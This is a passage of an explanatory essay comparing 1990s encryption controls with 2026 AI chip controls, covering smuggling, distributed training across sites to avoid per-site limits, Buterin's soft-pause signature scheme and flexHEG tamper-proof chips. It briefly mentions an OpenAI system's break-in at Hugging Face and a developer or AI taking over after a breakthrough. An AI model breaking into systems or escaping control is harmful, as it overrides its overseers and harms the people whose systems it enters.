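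Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is also growing, by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued for three years, a purchase with the computing power of 10,000 H100s would be as small a share of quarterly sales as 640 H100s are now, and officials would have to find it in a much larger market.

Finally, a developer could spread a training run over many small sites so that none of them looks important. This is difficult because the chips all update one shared model and have to keep exchanging their updates. For a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), a full exchange at two bytes per parameter is 200 gigabytes. A fast link inside a data centre, at 400 gigabits a second, moves that in four seconds, while an ordinary one-gigabit internet connection takes about 27 minutes. Researchers reduce the delay by letting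 each site work alone for longer and by compressing what it sends, but this makes training less efficient.

Ben Lilly, who writes an investment newsletter, claims that distributed training has grown from models of under a billion parameters to 100 billion in two years. Bitcoin Magazine's *AI's Bitcoin Moment*, which relays the claim, doesn't name the run behind the larger figure, and Lilly was also recommending investment in the field. Even if he is right, parameters measure only a model's size. Someone can train a large model briefly and badly, so only the total computation would show whether scattered sites can match a large data centre.

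Spreading the work across sites helps a developer avoid inspectors and rules that apply to single buildings. To use 10,000 H100s in groups below the November limit, a Chinese company would need at least 14 separate sites, and these might count as linked under the rule because they would share work over a network during the run. The company would still need all 10,000 chips, so if each one carried a meter or needed a licence, spreading them across buildings would make no difference.

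### Foreign buyers

The fourth step of the argument could be right even if the others are wrong. A limit that worked perfectly could still drive customers away, and then American companies would lose sales and the government would have fewer chips to control.

The best-known evidence is China's July 2025 summons of Nvidia over the H20 chip. CSIS reports that the Chinese regulator relied on claims from American experts, and that the United States had allowed sales of the chip to resume only weeks earlier. Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor, and no law required one, so the regulator was reacting to a suspected control. Similarly, in the late 1990s, foreign companies told customers that all American encryption had a backdoor.

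Chinese buyers have since moved towards domestic chips. Nvidia's shipments in China fell 44 per cent in the year to the first half of 2026, and Huawei's rose from a little over 300,000 to 572,000. But fear of tracking is only one possible cause. Washington had banned Nvidia's best chips, and Beijing made companies seek approval before importing the permitted ones. The United States allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in December 2025, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had reached mainland China by November 2026. American conditions slowed the shipments, and Beijing was reportedly reluctant to buy. Xu said Chinese customers accept weaker chips because the supply is guaranteed.

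This makes China poor evidence for how other buyers would react, since its government had decided to replace American chips anyway. For other countries, CSIS points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter partly because they worry about American control through its software. CSIS predicts that chip makers in Europe and Israel would gain from similar worries, but it doesn't name a buyer of AI chips who has switched because of a tracking rule. A country that wanted to switch would struggle to find enough chips, given Huawei's shortage.

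CSIS also cites Clipper, saying that European and Asian firms sold alternatives and American companies lost business. American companies did lose business in the 1990s, but the documented losses, such as the sales to German banks that went to Brokat, came from limits on key length. Clipper sold too little to have caused large losses. The episode does support the narrower point that suspicion spreads from a controlled product to others from the same country.

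Nvidia's recent conduct suggests that it thinks customers will accept strict terms. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia told cloud providers to keep at least 51 per cent of their services with customers outside China, and that it halved its list of pre-approved Asian buyers. It also made its tracking tool a condition of official partner status in Southeast Asia. Nvidia was under heavy political pressure at the time, but it could impose these terms because its customers had few alternatives. They may still use the next few years to find other suppliers.

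### Forbidden encryption in 1995 and ten thousand chips in 2026

The difference between the two cases is clearest from the buyer's side. A foreigner in 1995 might have wanted encryption that American law barred companies from exporting, while a Chinese company in 2026 might want 10,000 H100s. An order of that size is realistic, because Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions includes one of about that size by Aperia, a Singapore cloud company whose chief executive has pleaded not guilty.

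| | PGP, 1995 | 10,000 H100s, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Free online, or $55 for the printed code | About $250 million from the manufacturer, or $375 million to $500 million at black-market rates |
| Where to get it | Any server or friend with a copy | About nine average black-market sellers of servers |
| Equipment | A personal computer | 1,250 servers of eight chips each, and 7 megawatts for the chips alone |
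| Cost of supplying a second user | Nothing | The same again |
| Effect of a seizure | None, since other copies remain | The buyer loses the chips |

The number of sellers comes from CNAS (2025), which searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found that the average server listing offered about 1,200 chips. CNAS warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable.

A large Chinese AI company can afford $500 million, so price alone won't stop it. The bigger obstacle is the quantity of chips it needs, because each shipment has to get past customs, auditors and informers, and getting one through doesn't help the next. PGP, by contrast, needed only a single release in 1991 to supply everyone who wanted it, and a three-year criminal investigation could not reverse that.

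### What a chip limit could reach, and for how long

A limit on exported data-centre chips would hardly affect the criminals Coin Center describes, because someone who wants help breaking into a computer can download a model and run it. But a government or company that wants to train the next leading model needs a great many chips, and most of the world's supply comes from companies under American law.

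| Activity | What a chip limit could do | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|
| Training the most advanced models | Slow a rival considerably, if the rules on renting also hold | Probably until about 2030, while Chinese output stays far behind |
| Training a model as good as today's best | Delay it | Less each year, as training gets cheaper |
| Running a model for millions of users | Raise the cost and restrict the scale | About as long as for advanced training, but chips already in China would keep working |
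| Running or retraining a published model on a small scale | Almost nothing | It is already too late |

So the claim that a control restricts only the law-abiding is about right for the last row of the table and mostly wrong for the first. The limits on advanced training depend on Chinese factories staying behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030, but it also expects growing Chinese production to ease the memory shortage over that period.

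Location checks could start within about a year of a new law, while American chips still have no good substitute. But stronger mechanisms under the Chip Security Act might not become compulsory until late 2030, and operating licences built into the hardware would probably take longer. The first step of the futility argument is wrong today for large buyers, but it could be true by then because Chinese buyers may have a real alternative.

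## Who holds the key, and the limits some decentralists accept

A chip limit that did reach its targets would raise a different worry, because whoever ran it would have power over much of the world's computing. Many decentralists consider this the main objection, and it applies even if the device has no flaws and smugglers can't get around it. These critics predict that the people in charge will widen the limit to cover dangers it was never meant for, use it against rivals while sparing friends, or be replaced by someone worse.

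### What officials did in the 1990s and in 2026

Clipper's two escrow agents were both in the executive branch. Splitting the keys between them protected users against a dishonest clerk, but much less against a president, who was in charge of both. A judge had to approve each wiretap, but the agents relied on a government lawyer to confirm the approval. Because the design was secret, outsiders could not check what else the chip might do.

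So few people bought the phones that nobody can say whether officials would have abused the keys. After the chip, officials proposed software escrow and then key recovery, which covered more kinds of product, before giving up almost all of these plans. The 1990s therefore support the prediction that officials will try to widen a control, but not the prediction that they will succeed.

They had more success in 2026, when the Commerce Department extended its licensing to chips that foreigners use over the internet, and Nvidia, under political pressure, required some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking tool.

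The June order on Anthropic's models is the best recent example of a control aimed at a chosen target. Four days later, in *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Prakash Narayanan, a host of the livestream *AI in the AM*, said that this kind of unstructured regulation looked "selective and vengeful almost". His guest, Shapira, who wants governments to pause AI, also thought the motives were bad, but he welcomed the order because it proved that the government could act. Neither man had inside knowledge of the decision, so their agreement about the motives is weak evidence. Both agreed, though, that the power was real and that officials had used it without clear rules.

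Controls can also shrink when the text is public and an industry opposes it, as the Chip Security Act did on its way through the House. The expansions of 2026 required only rule changes by officials and companies, not new devices. But a built-in control makes the next expansion easier. To extend Clipper from telephones to computers, the government would have had to get millions of people to buy new hardware, whereas a limit on chips that accept remote updates could be extended by whoever holds the signing key, just by issuing an update.

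### Decentralists who want no control at all

Coin Center admits open technology will help criminals as well as dissidents. It thinks concentrated power is more dangerous than "a handful of criminal syndicates", and that governments should punish bad conduct after the fact instead of controlling everyone's tools.

Coin Center makes the same argument about cryptocurrency. The CLARITY Act, a bill in Congress, would protect software developers who have no power to seize their users' assets or stop their transactions. A former National Security Council official objected that people with power should be accountable for it. Coin Center agrees but replies that these developers have no such power. A law requiring them to add a control would create that power, and someone would then have to hold them accountable for it. By the same reasoning, a government can't order a chip maker to shut down a rival's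 data centre if the chip maker has no means of doing so.

The essay also argues that a country loses friends by imposing controls. It cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told American diplomats to play down foreign fears of AI kill switches, and says it would be better not to have a kill switch.

Punishment after the fact works for theft and fraud, but less well when the harm is very large or nobody intended it. The OpenAI system's break-in at Hugging Face, which Coin Center itself cites, left no criminal to punish. A court could still hold OpenAI responsible for an accident of that size, but people who favour a pause worry about accidents so large that no working courts would remain.

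Guillaume Verdon objects to a pause for a different reason. He runs Extropic, a company that develops AI hardware, and under the name Beff Jezos he is the best-known advocate of effective accelerationism, or e/acc. In 2026 he debated Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, on a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The summary of a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describes e/acc as the view that people should push progress forward as quickly as possible. Buterin's alternative, d/acc, would accelerate more carefully, to avoid both concentrated power and loss of control over AI. (The "d" stands for words such as "defensive" and "decentralized".)

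If faster progress is the goal, a pause does harm no matter who orders it, so sharing the key among many independent bodies would do little to win over someone with Verdon's view. It would not satisfy Coin Center either, because the chokepoint would still exist.

### Buterin's last resort

Buterin fears government power too, but he doesn't think leaving chips alone would keep power spread out. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, he said that if every AI developer grows at the same exponential rate, the ratios between them stay the same. If the growth rate rises as systems improve, a developer with a small lead pulls further ahead, and in the worst case one breakthrough lets it take over. Coin Center's position is safer if the main threat is the state, while Buterin's makes more sense if a private company or an AI system could become as dangerous.

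Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, answered critics in the AI safety field who had told him that strong AI might be only a few years away, too soon for his defensive technologies to be ready. He would first rely on legal liability, including for the owners of computers that an AI hacks and then uses to cause a catastrophe. If that were not enough, he would accept what he calls a soft pause:

1. Factories would put a trusted module in industrial-scale AI hardware, but not in consumer devices.
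2. Every week, three major international bodies would each sign a message allowing the hardware to run. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties.
3. The module would check for all three signatures and let the chip run for another week.
4. The message would not name any particular device, so the same signatures would work for every chip. If one body did not sign, all the chips would stop.

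An ordinary operating licence applies to one chip, so the provider can refuse one customer and serve another. Buterin's version would prevent the provider from choosing between customers. He adds that the chips could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can alter unnoticed. The three bodies then could not secretly give signatures to a favoured user during a pause.

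The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. Buterin contrasts this with export controls, which assume that one side is trustworthy, and with Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States win the race and then force limits on China. He would rather limit everyone equally. He says the pause is only a stopgap, because in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

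The pause would not be available immediately, because chips already in use have no module. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power grows 2.5-fold each year, which is Epoch AI's figure for growth in quarterly sales, and that every new industrial chip has the module. Older chips would still provide 40 per cent of the total after one year, 16 per cent after two, 10 per cent after about two and a half, and 1 per cent after five. Factories would therefore have to start adding the module years before anyone needed the pause.

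### Buterin's statements in 2026

In February 2026, Coinlive reported that Buterin still thought restricting the supply of industrial-grade hardware could be a practical and non-dystopian way to delay artificial general intelligence. He was open to the popular movement against data centres but warned that blocking them only in crowded areas would make little difference.

In July he proposed "slowdown triggers", conditions agreed in advance that would start a temporary halt. Srugim's *הקריאה למאסק וצוקרברג*, a report in Hebrew, lists his examples as a global pandemic, a sharp rise in unemployment from automation, and signs that people were losing control of the technology. Development would continue as normal until one of these happened.

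On 3 November, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres. Five days later Buterin wrote that "a slowdown in compute hyper-scaling seems quite net good", according to Frances (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*. He argued that the delay would be short, because better algorithms would let today's data centres do in four years what larger ones could do in two. He thought the extra time would help people prepare for cyberattacks and biological risks, and that science would lose little because many things besides AI hold it back. However, a delay of only two years would give people only two more years to prepare.

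In December Vitalik Buterin criticised a plan in which one supposedly safe company would gain a decisive lead, halt its rivals worldwide and solve the safety problem in private. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he wants publicly available models, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight instead.

He had therefore gone from supporting a slowdown as an emergency measure to supporting slower data-centre building in general, though he still opposed giving one institution control. A soft pause is compatible with open models, because people could keep running published models on consumer hardware while industrial chips were off. But they could also keep running any dangerous models already published.

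### flexHEG: chips with rules that states could set

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more elaborate design for ARIA, a British government research funding agency. A flexHEG device would seal the AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, which would monitor everything going in and out. The second processor could prove facts about the work without revealing the details, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train. It could also enforce rules, such as stopping a large training run that had skipped a safety test.

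Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could set the rules. In the international version, changing the rules would need signatures from certain key states or from a large majority of the members. The processor might also have to install an update about every three months or disable the chip. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses. The designers would keep this tamper response separate from the processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

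David Dalrymple, who had the original idea, wanted a version that would have answered much of the argument from power. The chip would have enforced public rules by itself, without reporting to any authority or revealing who owned it. Those rules would also have limited what rules could be added later, so that a future government could not require the chip to report.

Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple himself, decided this was probably infeasible, at least at first. A chip can't detect malicious intent. Early devices would need physical inspections, so inspectors would have to know who owned the chips and where they were. To make a chip reject any update containing a backdoor, engineers would have to define "backdoor" precisely enough for a machine to recognise one, and the definition would have to be almost perfect from the start. Even if they managed that, the people with the power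 to set the rules might not choose to limit themselves.

They concede that a worldwide system for controlling computing power could be abused. They think a chip that only verifies claims and has no forced updates would best preserve the spirit of the original idea. This design gives up enforcement to reduce the danger of abuse.

### The Clipper objections applied to both designs

| Objection | Clipper | Buterin's soft pause | flexHEG |
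|---|---|---|---|
| Secret design | The cipher and access field were classified | The signatures could be public, and checking them needs no secret method | The design would be open, and experts could take sample chips apart |
| Dependent key holders | Two agents in one executive branch | Three international bodies, which Buterin does not name | Anyone from the owner to a group of states |
| Selective use | Officials could decrypt one chosen phone | All industrial chips run or none do | Rules could single out certain work, places or devices |
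| Repair | Fixing the checksum meant making new chips | Buterin gives no procedure for replacing a lost or stolen key | Updates could fix flaws but could also change the rules |
| Consumer devices | Intended for ordinary telephones | Industrial hardware only | Intended for the largest AI projects |

The soft pause protects best against selective use. If the June order had worked this way, the government could not have cut off two Anthropic models without stopping every industrial AI chip in the world, including its own contractors' chips. The weak point is the firmware, because whoever controls the maker's firmware-signing key might give a friend a version that skips the weekly check. Buterin suggests random inspections, which would help wherever inspectors could get in.

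flexHEG is harder to judge because the hardware doesn't determine who is in charge. With a dozen rival states sharing control, it would be much better protected than Clipper. With one government holding the only key, it would be worse, because that government could stop the work and not just monitor it. The number of key holders can mislead for the soft pause too. If the same two governments appointed and paid for all three international bodies, the three signatures would provide little protection.

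Supporters and critics disagree most about consumer devices. Scott Alexander supports Plan A, a set of chip regulations that would mainly cover specialised AI chips. In his blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on Astral Codex Ten, he predicts that the AI chip industry would go from average to among the most annoyingly regulated in America, with little effect on freedom elsewhere. A reader replied that he feared a future government would register or restrict machines like the cheap home computer he had built from old server parts in 2016, though he was not worried about his phone. He quoted Alexander's suggestion that if consumer chips became powerful enough, phone and laptop chips would probably be modified so they couldn't train AI.

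Buterin's five-year estimate makes this a near-term problem. Once a laptop can do the work that worried people, the authorities must either let the control lapse or extend it to home computers. He would let it lapse, and he expects that having to go online every week would annoy consumers enough to stop anyone extending the control to them. This seems optimistic, since most laptops are online every day and their owners would hardly notice the check.

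### Three signatures or two

The number of required signatures affects how often the chips stop by accident and how much power each body has. Suppose that each of three bodies independently fails to sign in 1 per cent of weeks, because of a cyberattack, a legal dispute or a mistake.

If all three bodies must sign, the chips run only in weeks when none of them fails. The chance of that is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97.03 per cent, so the chips stop in about 3 per cent of weeks. If two signatures are enough, the chips stop only when at least two bodies fail in the same week. The chance that exactly two fail is 3 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99, and the chance that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, which add up to about 0.03 per cent.

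| Signatures needed | Weeks with an accidental halt | Bodies that must refuse to stop all chips | Bodies that must sign to defeat a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of three | About 3 per cent, or one week in 34 | One | Three |
| Two of three | About 0.03 per cent, or one week in 64 years | Two | Two |
| One of three | About 0.0001 per cent | Three | One |

Under Buterin's three-of-three rule, any one of the three bodies can stop the world's industrial AI chips, and all three must agree to restart them, so one body could prolong a pause that the other two wanted to end. A government that captured the weakest body would gain the same power. This is close to what the argument from power predicts, even though three bodies share control.

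The two-of-three rule keeps any single body from shutting down the chips and prevents nearly all accidental shutdowns. But two captured bodies could keep the chips running through a real emergency. Buterin chose the rule that makes a pause easiest to start, which makes sense for someone who thinks runaway AI is the greater danger. Someone more worried about a hostile government or a blackmailer should prefer two of three.

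The advantage of the two-of-three rule depends on the bodies failing independently. If an internet failure or a war also stopped all three from signing in 0.1 per cent of weeks, accidental halts under that rule would rise from 0.03 to about 0.13 per cent of weeks. The bodies would need separate computers and staff, and probably different host countries.

### Military chips, factories and the decision to stop

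Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and that any safety law a government passes will exempt its own forces by default. His all-or-nothing signature makes it hard to exempt a user once the chips are in service, but a government could still order a separate batch without the module and install it in a base that admits no inspectors. The pause would then stop civilian chips and leave military ones running, the opposite of what Buterin wants.

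Control of the factories is therefore as important as control of the signatures. Petrie and colleagues say that states able to make chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing ordinary ones again. Their simple model suggests that an agreement would last if cheating gave a state no more than a 75 per cent chance of winning the race, racing carried at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and winning were worth less than about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power.

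If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, these figures make cheating worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is roughly equal to the 1 for keeping the agreement. For a state that valued winning at twice the present balance, cheating would be worth 1.35. Whether the agreement held would therefore depend heavily on how much the leaders wanted to win.

In October 2026, a group of more than two dozen researchers proposed limiting what chips can do when they are made, without requiring weekly signatures. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes this "hardwired pause". For about ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train leading models and would instead make chips designed only to run existing ones. No outside body could switch these chips off by withholding a signature, and businesses could keep using AI throughout.

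Somebody would still have power over the factories. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of the group, notes that the most advanced chip-printing machines come only from the Dutch company ASML, which depends on one German firm for its mirrors. A few governments could therefore enforce the pause, but they could also decide who was exempt. Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, told Nautilus that the chips could be set to run only approved models. Whoever approved the models would again have the power to choose targets.

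A soft pause might also never happen, because it would stop the AI chips that hospitals, banks and power companies had come to rely on. The three bodies would face enormous pressure to keep signing, and would probably refuse only after a disaster. Triggers agreed in advance would reduce the pressure, because the bodies could say they were following a rule. But officials would still have to decide whether automation had caused a rise in unemployment, or whether a strange incident was a sign of lost control.

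flexHEG could be used earlier and at much lower cost, for example by blocking only new training runs above a certain size. For the same reason, the states in charge would be more tempted to use it for other purposes. Buterin's pause is so costly that nobody would use it to settle a trade dispute, but that cost could also make the three bodies wait too long in a real emergency.
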